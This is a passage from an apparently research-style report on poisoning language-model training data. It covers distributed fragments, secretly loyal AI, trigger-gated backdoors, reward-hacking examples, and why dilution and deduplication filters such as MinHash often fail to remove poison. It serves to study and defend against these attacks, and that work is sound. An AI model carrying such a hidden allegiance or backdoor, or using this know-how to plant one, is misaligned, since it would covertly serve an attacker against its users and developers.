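| Chemistry | Wrongly limits aromaticity, a chemical property, to molecules like benzene | 43% |
| Chemistry | Recommends a certain VPN, a service that hides internet traffic | 69% |
| Chemistry | Exaggerates how anonymous a VPN makes its users | 22% |
| Various programming tasks | Uses a wrongly named software package in code that collects web data | 98% |

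The programming test used a larger dataset, with 200 changed examples among 20,000. In the two tests about chemistry, the behaviour never appeared in answers on unrelated topics.

Recommendations spread more easily than false beliefs. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest this is because a false belief has to compete with correct information from pretraining. Letting the model reason for longer initially reduced the false belief by 12%, but the belief returned when the model reasoned for longer still. The recommendations held steady throughout.

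Textbook promotion may differ from the chain of maths problems because the poison doesn't conflict with the answer. A correct solution can include praise for a textbook, so nothing in training pushes the model to discard the praise. And when a user later asks for a textbook, the model hasn't been trained to give a different answer.

A developer might well keep such a dataset, because the rest of its examples taught the model to reason, and the model's score on 500 maths problems rose from 78% to 88%. Three more passes of training on clean reasoning data only reduced the effect from 81% to 80%. In a smaller model, training on preferred maths solutions reduced it from 60% to 51%, but the maths score fell too.

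The main weakness of this evidence for distributed poisoning is that every changed example names the product. The model had ten complete advertisements to learn from and didn't have to combine them to infer anything. The tasks were also less separate than they seem. No training question was about online privacy, but the material added to the chemistry reasoning was, because the researchers had first generated it as answers to privacy questions.

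Automated review was still poor at detecting these examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated each reasoning trace for consistency, and a threshold that rejected 14% of clean examples caught only 18% of the examples in which another model had smoothly blended in the new material. A person checking for out-of-place content, such as a VPN recommendation in a chemistry solution, would have done better.

*Thought-Transfer* is therefore most useful as evidence for the fourth condition. It shows that incidental content in training examples can change a model's behavior on another task, at least when the aim is as simple as a product recommendation.

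### Can pretraining create a loyalty?

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoned web documents could produce a sophisticated loyalty, though they call the matter unclear. Such a loyalty may require precise changes to behaviour, and an attacker who works through pretraining can't control which documents survive filtering or how they affect the model. They also think a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty differ mainly in what the model is capable of. If so, the same poison that gives one model a simple bias could give a more capable model a loyalty that it makes its own plans to pursue.

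The forum post *Pre-training data poisoning likely makes installing secret…* makes the best case for the opposite view. It grants that pretraining alone is unlikely to create a loyalty, because knowing about loyal agents doesn't make a model loyal. But it argues that web documents could teach the model during pretraining who the principal is, what the principal wants and how a devoted agent behaves. Later training would then need fewer and less obvious examples to turn that knowledge into behaviour.

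In the post's example, novels or invented case studies in the pretraining data could describe a fictional loyal agent in detail, and post-training could later supply harmless biographical details that lead the model to adopt that character. A reviewer at either stage would see only half of the attack. *a research agenda for secret loyalties* lists the same possibility among the attacks that researchers still have to test.

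Fondness for a country doesn't distinguish an agent from an admirer, but the favourite song of a fictional character whom the model knows to be an agent might. The incriminating material would then be in the story, where readers expect to find spies. But the story would describe the loyalty openly, so the attack would pass the first test of a distributed poison only if a reviewer didn't recognise a novel about a loyal agent as a statement of the aim.

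Some evidence suggests that preparation of this kind can work. After training on descriptions of a chatbot that favoured words beginning with vowels, GPT-4o learned to do the same more quickly, though the behaviour was trivial and the descriptions were given in fine-tuning rather than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that how pretraining text describes AI influences whether the model behaves as its developers intend. If so, pretraining can affect dispositions as well as knowledge. But a general tendency to behave well or badly is not an allegiance to a particular person or company.

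A more practical objection is that the second half of the attack needs access to post-training data. That usually requires an insider, who may have simpler options. In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee argues that an attacker would do best to add a loyalty at the end of training, when little remains that could remove it. A loyalty added earlier would also have to make the model resist correction.

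In the essay, Banerjee is less worried about imprecision than in the report with Aarne. Banerjee accepts that training a model to be loyal to one dictator might make it support dictators in general, but sees little evidence that this will be a serious obstacle, partly because the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger trained stayed narrow. However, they stayed narrow only in models that were also trained on thousands of matching refusals. Without those refusals, the loyalty spread to similar politicians, and someone who scatters documents across the web would find it hard to supply the right contrasting examples in the right proportions.

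The forum post proposes an experiment that could show how much pretraining matters. Researchers would train one model on documents about a principal and another without them, then measure how much post-training data it takes to give each model the same loyalty and how easily auditors notice that data. Using a fictional principal and a harmless form of favouritism would avoid creating a dangerous model.

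## Whether the effect survives dilution

Dilution means mixing poisoned documents with clean ones, so that the poisoned documents form a smaller share of the data. Almost all of a language model's pretraining text has nothing to do with any attacker, so one might expect it to overwhelm the poison's effect. If poisoned documents make up a millionth of the corpus, only about a millionth of the text that adjusts the model's weights pushes towards the attacker's aim.

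Bayes' rule suggests that dilution shouldn't matter. A document about gardening is equally likely to exist whether or not City 50337 is Paris, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it leaves the odds unchanged. An ideal reader could read a billion such documents without losing anything it had learned from the distances. The effect would depend on the number of fragments, not their share of the corpus. Real models have limited capacity and can forget, so experiments are needed to determine whether dilution weakens the effect in practice.

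### A fixed number of documents

For simple backdoors, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. Each contained a trigger phrase followed by several hundred random tokens, usually after some ordinary text. The aim was to make the models write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

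The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured the backdoor by how much perplexity rose after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict, and a rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training.

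The larger models also saw more clean data, so their size might have made up for the dilution. To check this, the researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. The extra clean data made little difference.

A second set of tests used a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. Souly and colleagues resumed training a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from its halfway point, with poison making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The model needed more of them when they were crowded into the same batches, the groups of examples used for each adjustment of the weights. The researchers suspect that the model has to take a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data. If so, spreading the poisoned documents far apart would not weaken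 the attack.

Later training on clean data did weaken the German backdoor. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, the researchers continued training for at least 1,700 steps without any poison, and its success rate slowly fell. The speed of the decline depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier training data, but they tried only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about why. In a real corpus, fragments that appear late in pretraining may therefore have more effect than those that appear early.

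The same was true of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The share of poison still matters for other kinds of harm. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that poisoning makes a model worse at predicting clean text, and that this damage grows roughly as a power law in the poison's share of the data. A backdoor can be an exception because it affects only inputs that contain the trigger, and the clean data doesn't cover those inputs.

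### Why fragments may need many more

The figure of 250 documents doesn't carry over to a poison spread across fragments. Every document in that experiment repeated the same trigger and showed the same behaviour, so each one was strong evidence for the complete rule. Fragments are weaker and more varied evidence.

Scattered fragments may also face contrary evidence. No clean document contained the trigger phrase, so nothing in the corpus contradicted the lesson. But a well-known company appears in many ordinary documents, and some of these are evidence against what the attacker wants the model to believe. Suppose that each fragment is 1.1 times as likely if the attacker's hypothesis is true, and that for every fragment the corpus holds ten ordinary documents on the subject, each 0.99 times as likely. One fragment and its ten neighbours together multiply the odds by 1.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about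 0.995. Each such group lowers the odds slightly, so adding fragments doesn't help the attacker if the proportion stays the same. Gardening articles are still irrelevant, but the share of fragments among documents on the same subject determines whether the odds rise or fall.

An obscure or invented subject would avoid this competition, but the model would also have less prior knowledge to build on.

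Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data. Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train a narrow loyalty, which suggests that they do, although those conversations were fine-tuning data and showed the loyalty openly. If a comment posted on the web has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents in and about 46 million to get 60,000 in.

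In their own training runs, Graf and colleagues made models prefer one company over another without a trigger, which makes the result a better guide to an allegiance. They poisoned 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the pretraining tokens, in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. Before instruction tuning, the poison shifted big models towards the favoured company about as much as it shifted small ones, particularly at the higher rates.

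Even those low percentages involved a lot of repetition, because each run drew its poison from just 40 short texts. If a text is about 50 tokens long, the largest model was trained on each one roughly 260 times at the lowest rate and 26,000 times at the highest. A set of fragments that all differ would not repeat any single claim this way.

### When a model ignores rare facts

In ordinary learning, a model can fail to remember repeated facts when it has too much else to learn. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed web text with short biographies of invented people, each giving facts such as a birth city and an employer. A model with 410 million weights remembered almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 30% or less of the data, but got about 80% of the facts right when they made up 40%.

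Longer training barely helped below this threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the 410-million-weight model still scored close to zero after seeing each person about 200 times, as did a model with 70 million weights after seeing each about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this by the model's limited capacity. A model trained to minimize overall error should store whatever improves its predictions most for the capacity it takes up. It should leave out a rare fact if using the same capacity for common phrases would improve its predictions more. Once such facts are frequent enough, or the model is large enough, it learns most of them at once.

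In their measurements, the number of exposures needed stays fixed only while the biographies are common. In the smaller model, as long as biographies made up more than about 40% of the data, the training needed to reach a given score was inversely proportional to their share. Halving the share doubled the training, so the model still had to see each person the same number of times. Below that level, the training needed rose much faster as the share fell, probably faster than exponentially.

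This doesn't contradict the result about 250 documents, because the backdoor was a single rule that took up little of the model's capacity. The smaller model in Gu and colleagues' experiment had to store five facts about each of 320,000 people.

A distributed poison falls somewhere between the two. It may have thousands of fragments, but only one latent behind them. Storing the latent could be worthwhile even if storing any single fragment is not, because the latent slightly improves the prediction of all of them. The size of the gain depends on the target. The location of City 50337 helps predict every distance, whereas a company's hidden merits might affect only a few words per document. If the gain is too small, the model is unlikely to learn either the fragments or the latent.

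### Clean data that strengthens a poison

Under some conditions, dilution makes a poison stronger. Clarke and colleagues named this homeopathic learning, after the belief that diluting a remedy increases its power. Their work included experiments on bird names, in which small models showed little of a nineteenth-century persona.

The clearest case used subliminal learning. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only lists of whole numbers in the right format, so no training example contained a German word. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 5,000 of these lists. The copy never answered in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

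Next they added lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. With 100,000 of these clean lists alongside the same 5,000 poisoned ones, the model answered 72% of prompts from Michael in German. It still answered everyone else in English.

The extra training steps don't explain the change. Training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for just as many steps left the rate at 0%, and using 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones raised it to at most 4%. Repetition wasn't necessary either, because a model trained only once on each of 50,000 poisoned and a million clean lists reached 84%. This matters for pretraining, where a model usually trains on most documents once or a few times.

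The attack therefore works best at an intermediate share of poison. In a training set fixed at 30,000 lists, German answers were absent when all the lists were clean and when all were poisoned, and peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned. A second set of runs gave only 36.7% at that share and peaked when 35% of the lists were poisoned, so neither the height nor the position of the peak is certain.

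An experiment with bird names gave a similar result without a teacher model. To the 600 examples that gave Michael outdated bird names, the researchers added 20,000 that gave James or Alice current ones. In Qwen3-8B, the share of answers to Michael that showed a nineteenth-century persona rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. In Gemma-3-4b-it, the share reached 77.3%. The lenient AI judge probably inflated these figures, but answers to other names rarely showed the persona.

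An image classifier behaved the same way. The researchers trained it on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch added, all labelled 7. The patch then made the classifier label 9.8% of other digits as 7. When the training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, that figure rose to 60.5%. So the effect doesn't depend on language or on any idea of a character.

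Each of these experiments uses contrastive clean data, meaning clean examples that match the poisoned ones in task and format but lack the trigger and the trait. A model trained only on the poisoned examples could connect German with either Michael or lists of numbers. The clean lists rule out the second connection. The refusals served the same purpose in Lamerton and Roger's experiment with the politician, but here the model hardly learned the behaviour without the clean lists.

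Measurements inside the models support this account. Clarke and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had moved each model's activations in the direction that corresponds to answering in German. In a model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone, the shift was 100 units for prompts with the name Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. In a model trained on 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the shift was 600 for Michael and about 30 for other names. An explicit instruction to answer in German moved the activations by 736 units.

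### A formula for the effect

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the idea with ridge regression, a standard way of fitting data that penalises large changes. In their simplified version, the model can attribute the trait to the task, by an amount *T*, or to the trigger, by an amount *G*. If the full strength of the trait is 1, training minimises

n_p(1 − T − G)² + q·n_c·T² + a·T² + c·G²

The first term is the error on the n_p poisoned examples, which contain both the task and the trigger, so *T* and *G* should add up to 1. The second is the error on the n_c clean examples, which contain the task but not the trigger, so *T* should be 0. *q* measures how well the clean examples match the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The last two terms are the penalties for changing the original model. The constant *a* is much smaller than *c* because the task is much more prominent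 in the text than a single name, so a smaller adjustment is enough to attach the trait to the task.

At the minimum, a small change in *T* or *G* makes no difference to the total. This gives two equations:

(a + q·n_c)·T = n_p(1 − T − G)  
c·G = n_p(1 − T − G)

The right-hand sides are equal, so T = cG/(a + q·n_c). Putting this into the second equation and solving for *G* gives the share of the trait that the model attributes to the trigger, which the researchers call *L*:

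L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

An ordinary conversation may contain the name Michael but no list of numbers, so *L* is also the share of the trait that appears in such a conversation.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with assumed rather than measured values, a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples, c/n_p is 0.3. Without clean data, the last term is 1,500/50, or 30, and *L* is 1/31.3, or about 0.03. About 96% of the trait is then tied to the task and has no effect in ordinary conversation. With 100,000 perfectly matched clean examples, the last term shrinks to about 0.015, and *L* rises to 0.76.

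| Clean examples added | L if they match exactly (q = 1) | L if they match poorly (q = 0.01) | L if they are unrelated (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.03 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first 10,000 matched examples. Poorly matched data also helps if there is enough of it, since 100,000 examples with *q* at 0.01 help as much as 1,000 exact matches. A web corpus contains an enormous amount of text that loosely resembles any given fragment, so an attacker might get some contrast without having to supply it. Nobody has measured *q* for web text, though, and it could be close to zero.

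The formula also caps *L* at 1/(1 + c/n_p), however much clean data there is. The cap is 0.77 for 5,000 poisoned examples, 0.25 for 500 and 0.03 for 50. Clean data can therefore make the poisoning work only if there are enough poisoned examples.

*L* is a share of the trait's strength, so it doesn't directly give the percentage of answers in German. The formula also doesn't explain why a large enough amount of poison sometimes works without clean data. Gemma-3-4b-it began to answer Michael in German after training on only about 50,000 poisoned lists.

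### The conditions it needs

The poisoned examples must share a feature that the clean ones lack. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every list, the share of German answers fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had exceeded 90% with the names. Clean data would therefore not make the poisoning more effective if the fragments had no common feature.

The shared feature works better if it already has some connection with the behaviour. The researchers trained one model on lists from five teachers, each of which answered in a different language and wrote for a different user. When the users were called Wilhelm, Pierre, Carlos, Juma and Dmitri, the model learned to answer each in the matching language, although its Swahili was only repetitive text. With common American names, it learned only German and French. An attacker might do better with a cue that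 suits the hidden persona, because the model would already associate the two to some extent.

The effect also depends on the kind of clean data. In the bird-name test, general instructions and answers had no effect when used instead of clean bird names. The modern names of the same species provided the best contrast. In training sets of 5,000 examples, 4% of them poisoned, Gemma-3-4b-it showed the persona in 74.3% of answers to Michael with this contrast, compared with 32.0% when the clean names came from Audubon's book.

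Mixing in other data sometimes increased misalignment. One test used examples of reward hacking, each with a system prompt telling the model to do nothing but satisfy the grading script. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when it was given that prompt. The rate was 15.7% when the examples were mixed with ordinary answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with a common set of general instructions, and 6.0% with maths problems.

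Too much clean data can also undo the gain. With 500 poisoned lists and 25,000 clean ones, two runs peaked at 10% and 24% German answers. With 200,000 clean lists, the peaks were 0% and 2%. The decline began roughly when batches averaged fewer than one poisoned list. Smaller batches also reduced the share of German answers, and 500 poisoned lists failed completely in batches of 64 or fewer.

It is doubtful whether this limit would apply to a large corpus. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the best rates stayed between 42% and 62% even when a batch held only 0.48 of them on average. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues gave their largest model were far sparser, at about one for every billion tokens, which is more than an ordinary batch holds. A model can evidently learn a strong, explicit signal despite long gaps between examples. The signal in a list of numbers is much fainter, and the signal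 in fragments may be closer to that.

### When clean data does drown the poison

Dilution with clean data can remove a trait that has no trigger. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of risky financial advice, which made 19% to 25% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. When they added 30,000 general instructions and answers, the rate dropped to between 3.4% and 6.4%, about the same as in the original model. But when the poisoned examples carried a system prompt telling the model to be malicious, adding the same clean data still left 49% to 54% of answers misaligned under that prompt, while the model looked normal without it.

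The regression shows why the trigger matters so much. Without a trigger, *G* disappears and only the task can carry the trait. The minimum is then at T = n_p/(n_p + a + q·n_c), and clean data can only reduce *T*. With the same constants and 5,000 poisoned examples, *T* is 0.99 without clean data and 0.05 with 100,000 matched clean examples.

Dilution can weaken subliminal learning without a trigger even faster than this. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues in which transmission nearly stopped when an unbiased teacher wrote 25% of the data. The regression would predict a loss of only about a quarter. They also cite work on training from human ratings, where an attack meant to work on any request failed when less than about 5% of the ratings were poisoned.

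Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, followed the decline more closely. They took sets of 10,000 number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, and replaced a growing share of each set with random numbers or with lists from a teacher without a preference. In general, the smaller the share of biased lists, the weaker the student model's preference for the animal. Their method for recovering the teacher's hidden instruction from the data stopped naming the animal at about the same dilution at which students stopped picking up the preference.

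Whether a model learns a weak signal also depends on how it is trained. Some Llama models learned almost nothing from undiluted lists, even though the lists contained enough information to identify the animal. When Hu, Koyejo and Potts added 16 meaningless tokens to these models' system prompt, the models picked up the preference. Training only the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers had a similar effect. So when a diluted poison fails in one test, the information may still be in the data, and a model trained with another developer's method might learn it.

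All this gives an attacker reason to prefer a hidden persona or allegiance that appears only on a cue. Ordinary documents show people and assistants without the trait, so they count against a persona that is always present, but not against one that appears only in circumstances they never describe. An allegiance to a company has a natural cue, because it need only affect conversations in which the company has something to gain. Ordinary documents about rival companies might even act as contrastive clean data. But ordinary documents about the favoured company would contain the cue without the trait, and the experiments with Michael included no such documents.

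### Survival through post-training

A poison in web text also has to survive post-training, which had little effect on the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in their agents. With the file path as the trigger, and again allowing 32 attempts per request, the attack on their largest model worked on 92.0% of requests after training on example answers, 91.3% after training on preferences between responses, and 92.7% after the final stage.

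The backdoor was barely visible before post-training because the model hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation with an agent. Clean examples taught it that format, which let the backdoor appear. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could have missed it. Testing performance on harmless tasks wouldn't have revealed it either, because the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones at every stage.

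The less natural trigger, a run of rare characters, was much weaker, working on 13.1%, 13.8% and 10.5% of requests after the three stages. With the file path as trigger, documents that imitated conversations had a final success rate of only 3.2%, far below that of ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean conversations overwrite a habit of responding in a certain way but don't correct something the model has come to believe. This could help a distributed poison, since fragments on the web would mostly be prose. However, the experiment didn't test a belief that the model had to infer.

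Dilution weakened this backdoor far more than the one that produced gibberish. Hu and colleagues tested smaller shares of poison for the rare-character trigger, with one training run per share. The final agent produced the command on 20.0% of requests when poison made up 0.1% of the data, on 0.8% at 0.01%, and on 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight rise at the lowest share is probably due to chance differences between runs. That share still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that had been enough for gibberish. The number of documents an attack needs depends on what the model has to do and on what training follows the poisoning.

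Post-training removes more of a preference when it isn't tied to a trigger. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, instruction tuning on clean data removed more than half of the shift towards the favoured company even in the smallest model, and more in larger ones. One likely reason for the difference is that the clean examples in Hu and colleagues' pipeline didn't contain the trigger, so training on them never corrected the response to it. A general preference can affect many conversations, including some that resemble the clean examples.

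Results for broader dispositions are mixed. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining*, about a billion tokens in all, described AIs behaving well or badly in situations like those in the tests. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that the effect on the models' own behaviour persisted through post-training. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reviews studies of similar documents added between pretraining and post-training. In one study, the effects survived later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, but in another they tended to disappear when the model learned to reason before answering.

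These documents openly described the behaviour they were meant to encourage, and there were far more of them than an outsider could expect to plant. If their effect sometimes does not survive post-training, a disposition that a model has only inferred from scattered hints may be even more fragile. But it could also be more durable if post-training never affects the facts from which the model inferred it.

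### The missing experiment

A search for a pretraining run on true fragments found none. The existing runs from scratch used complete backdoor rules, open statements of a preference or explicit stories about AI. Clarke and colleagues tested indirect evidence, but only in fine-tuning, and they say they haven't tried pretraining.

The experiment could use a harmless target, such as the location of a city identified only by a code name. Researchers would pretrain several models from scratch on clean corpora of increasing size, first with the number of distance statements fixed, then with their share of the corpus fixed. If the models identify the city after the same number of statements in every corpus, inference from fragments follows the same rule as a simple backdoor. If the number has to grow with the corpus, large corpora offer some protection.

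The result would be more informative with two comparison groups. One group of models would be trained on documents that name the city, to measure how much harder it is to learn the fact from fragments than from a plain statement. The other would be trained on the fragments plus many ordinary distance statements about other cities, to test whether contrastive clean data helps in pretraining. Testing every model before and after clean post-training would show whether an inferred fact lasts as long as a stated one. A harmless persona would need a separate run, because post-training might replace the persona with the usual assistant while leaving the fact about the city intact.

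## What deduplication and quality filters remove

The researchers who pretrained poisoned models put the poison directly into the training data. A document on the web first has to get through a data pipeline, a series of programs that discards most raw web pages and turns the rest into a training corpus. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of models whose training data is public, gives document counts for almost every step. The developers started with pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive.

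| Step | What the programs compare | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Parts of a page with rules for telling main text from menus and other clutter | 252.6 billion |
| Address blocklist, simple rules, language filter | One document with fixed lists and limits | 38.8 billion |
| Exact deduplication | A fingerprint of each document with those of all the others | 12.8 billion |
| Near-duplicate removal | Pairs of documents, by wording | 9.8 billion |
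| Removal of repeated passages | Long strings of text across documents | 9.7 billion |
| Quality classifier and topic mixing | One document with samples of good and ordinary text, then whole topics by their effect on test scores | 3.15 billion |

Some developers also have a model rewrite documents. Deduplication is the only step that compares documents with each other, and it compares their wording, so no step checks what several documents imply together.

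### Steps that look at one document

A comment under a hiking blog might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney. An extractor can remove that comment at the first step, when it separates the page's main text from everything else. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors on the same web pages, then applied the same filters and deduplication to each result. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one. Whether a page reaches a model can therefore depend on the choice of extractor, which outsiders usually can't see.

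Olmo 3's developers next applied simple rules. They removed pages from blocked addresses, pages that were too short or too long, and pages with too many symbols, too much internal repetition or common spam phrases. They then kept only English text. These rules are applied to the whole page, so the comment makes little difference to whether the hiking blog passes unless it is very long or odd. A page containing only the sentence about City 50337 would probably be too short.

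A quality classifier is a small model that gives each document a score. The developers of Olmo 3 trained one to distinguish instructions, explanations and chat transcripts from ordinary web text, so pages that resemble the first group score well. For the model described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company Reflection had a language model label several hundred thousand documents as worth keeping or not, then trained a classifier on the labels. Reflection also tested two widely used classifiers on a small set of hand-picked good and bad pages. One ranked a good page above a bad one about 65% of the time and the other 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Developers evidently disagree about what quality is, so one may keep a page that another drops.

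Olmo 3's developers then divided the documents into 24 topics and, within each topic, 20 levels of quality. They trained many small models on different mixtures of topics and used the test scores to choose a mixture, which strongly favoured science and software. They left out low-quality pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A fragment on a good science page could therefore appear in the training data several times, while the same fragment on a mediocre page on another topic might not appear at all.

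None of these steps checks whether a document is correct. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. The researchers found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of its code samples. A public pipeline for cleaning code still passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. They conclude that such pipelines select documents by their format.

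Some of this material has already entered datasets used to train models. Zhang, Jiang and their co-workers found 564 distinct documents from three such sites in Common Crawl. One page of machine-generated text, from a tool that traps crawlers in an endless maze, had also reached FineWeb, a large public training corpus. Unlike most of the evidence on filtering, these are real cases, but the people who made the material wanted to waste crawlers' time or spoil training data, and nobody has reported an effect on a model.

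*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that scores every web document on several qualities, including factual accuracy, and keeps only those that score well overall. This filter might catch some of Poison Fountain's output. It would be less useful against a distributed poison, whose fragments can all be true, as in a one-sided selection of facts about two companies.

### How programs find near-copies

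Exact deduplication computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the text of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. This takes little compute, and it removes a great many documents because crawlers visit the same pages repeatedly. In *CuraWeb* (2026), it cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. But changing a single letter changes the fingerprint, so developers also need a way to find documents that are almost the same. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes MinHash as the usual method at this scale.

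MinHash starts by breaking each document into overlapping runs of words. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) uses runs of five words. The similarity *s* of two documents is the number of different runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two together.

Computing *s* for every pair among billions of documents would take far too long, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function gives each run of words an effectively random number, and the program records the lowest number in each document. Every run in the two documents is equally likely to have the lowest number overall. The two recorded numbers match if that run is in both documents and differ if it isn't, so the probability of a match is exactly *s*.

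One match proves little, so the program repeats the lottery with many hash functions and sorts the results into *b* buckets of *r* numbers each. Two documents count as near-duplicates if all *r* numbers match in at least one bucket. The chance of this in a given bucket is s^r, the chance that it fails in every bucket is (1 − s^r)^b, and so

probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

FineWeb uses 112 hash functions in 14 buckets of 8 to catch documents that are at least 75% similar. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual version, keeps these settings.

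| Similarity *s* | Probability of a match with r = 8 and b = 14 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.6 | 21% |
| 0.75 | 77% |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% |

Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word article alters five of its 196 five-word runs. The two versions have a similarity of 0.95, so the program is almost certain to match them. Two fragments from the harmless example are "The distance from City 50337 to Sydney is about 16,900 kilometres" and "The distance from City 50337 to Nairobi is about 6,500 kilometres". They share two of their twelve distinct five-word runs, so *s* is about 0.17 and the chance of a match is about 1 in 120,000. MinHash therefore almost never matches such fragments, even though they look alike to a person and carry evidence for the same latent.

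Developers differ in what they do with a match. FineWeb's programs accept every match without a second check and group linked matches into clusters. If A matches C and B matches C, the programs keep only one of the three documents, chosen at random. The program in *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) removes one of a matched pair only if the two documents' estimated similarity is at least 0.8. After a match, Beam's developers usually count how many tokens they would have to change to turn one document into the other. These second checks protect documents that matched by accident, so they make deduplication even less likely to remove fragments with different wording.

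Deduplication also misses copies that fall outside the set of documents being compared. Penedo and colleagues first removed near-duplicates across all 96 of their snapshots of the web. This deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, and in the snapshot they examined, the remaining text was worse than the removed text. They then deduplicated each snapshot separately, so copies of one page can survive in several snapshots. Olmo 3's developers split their documents into 32 groups and looked for near-duplicates only within each group.

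Removing duplicate documents also leaves many near-copies of shorter passages. *The mosaic memory of large language models* examined SlimPajama, a corpus whose makers had already deduplicated its documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 near-copies in which about a tenth of the tokens differed. The paper also found that models retain information from near-copies, often about as well as from exact copies.

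### Same meaning, different words

These methods miss most reworded text. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched Olmo 3's training data for reworded test questions and applied the checks that developers use to keep test questions out of training data. MinHash combined with a search for shared runs of 13 tokens removed 0.09% of the reworded pairs for one programming test and none for another. The best single method removed 6.5%, and all the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6% for the two tests.

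In each of those pairs, the two items posed the same task, or one contained the idea needed to solve the other. Two fragments of a distributed poison have less in common, since each can contain a different claim.

Semantic deduplication compares meanings instead. A model turns each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. The program groups documents with close embeddings and keeps one from each set of very close neighbours. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), researchers tried the method on about 100 million documents but dropped it because it would have taken too much computation at full scale. It is practical for smaller collections. In *ManufactuBERT* (2025), developers applied it after MinHash to web text about manufacturing, and the two steps together removed about 80% of the documents.

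This method could catch a poison that states one claim in many ways. It might also catch the City 50337 fragments by accident. Sentences about the distance from one city to another are so alike that their embeddings could be close, and a program that kept only one sentence from each group of similar ones would remove most of the evidence, along with much ordinary geography. In the search by Spiesberger and colleagues, 60% to 85% of the pairs with an embedding similarity above 0.8 were real duplicates, and the rest were only similar.

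Semantic deduplication would probably not remove fragments on unrelated subjects. A remark about music and a remark about breakfast can both point to the same historical figure, but each embedding represents the subject of its own text, and the only link between the texts is a person neither mentions. No published test has measured how semantic deduplication affects such fragments.

Varied wording may also help the model learn the poison, as it did with the biographical facts in *Physics of Language Models*. Spiesberger and colleagues found mixed evidence. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or reworded copies of half the questions in a test, then tested it on both halves. On a programming test, exact copies raised its score by 17 percentage points on the questions it had trained on and by 9 on the others. Reworded copies raised it by 2 and 7 points. Reworded copies therefore helped more on new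 questions than on familiar ones, but exact copies still helped slightly more on the new questions. On a test of reasoning about stories, both kinds of copy added about 20 points on both halves. Rewording therefore takes little away from what the model learns, though it may not add much either.

### How many planted comments get through

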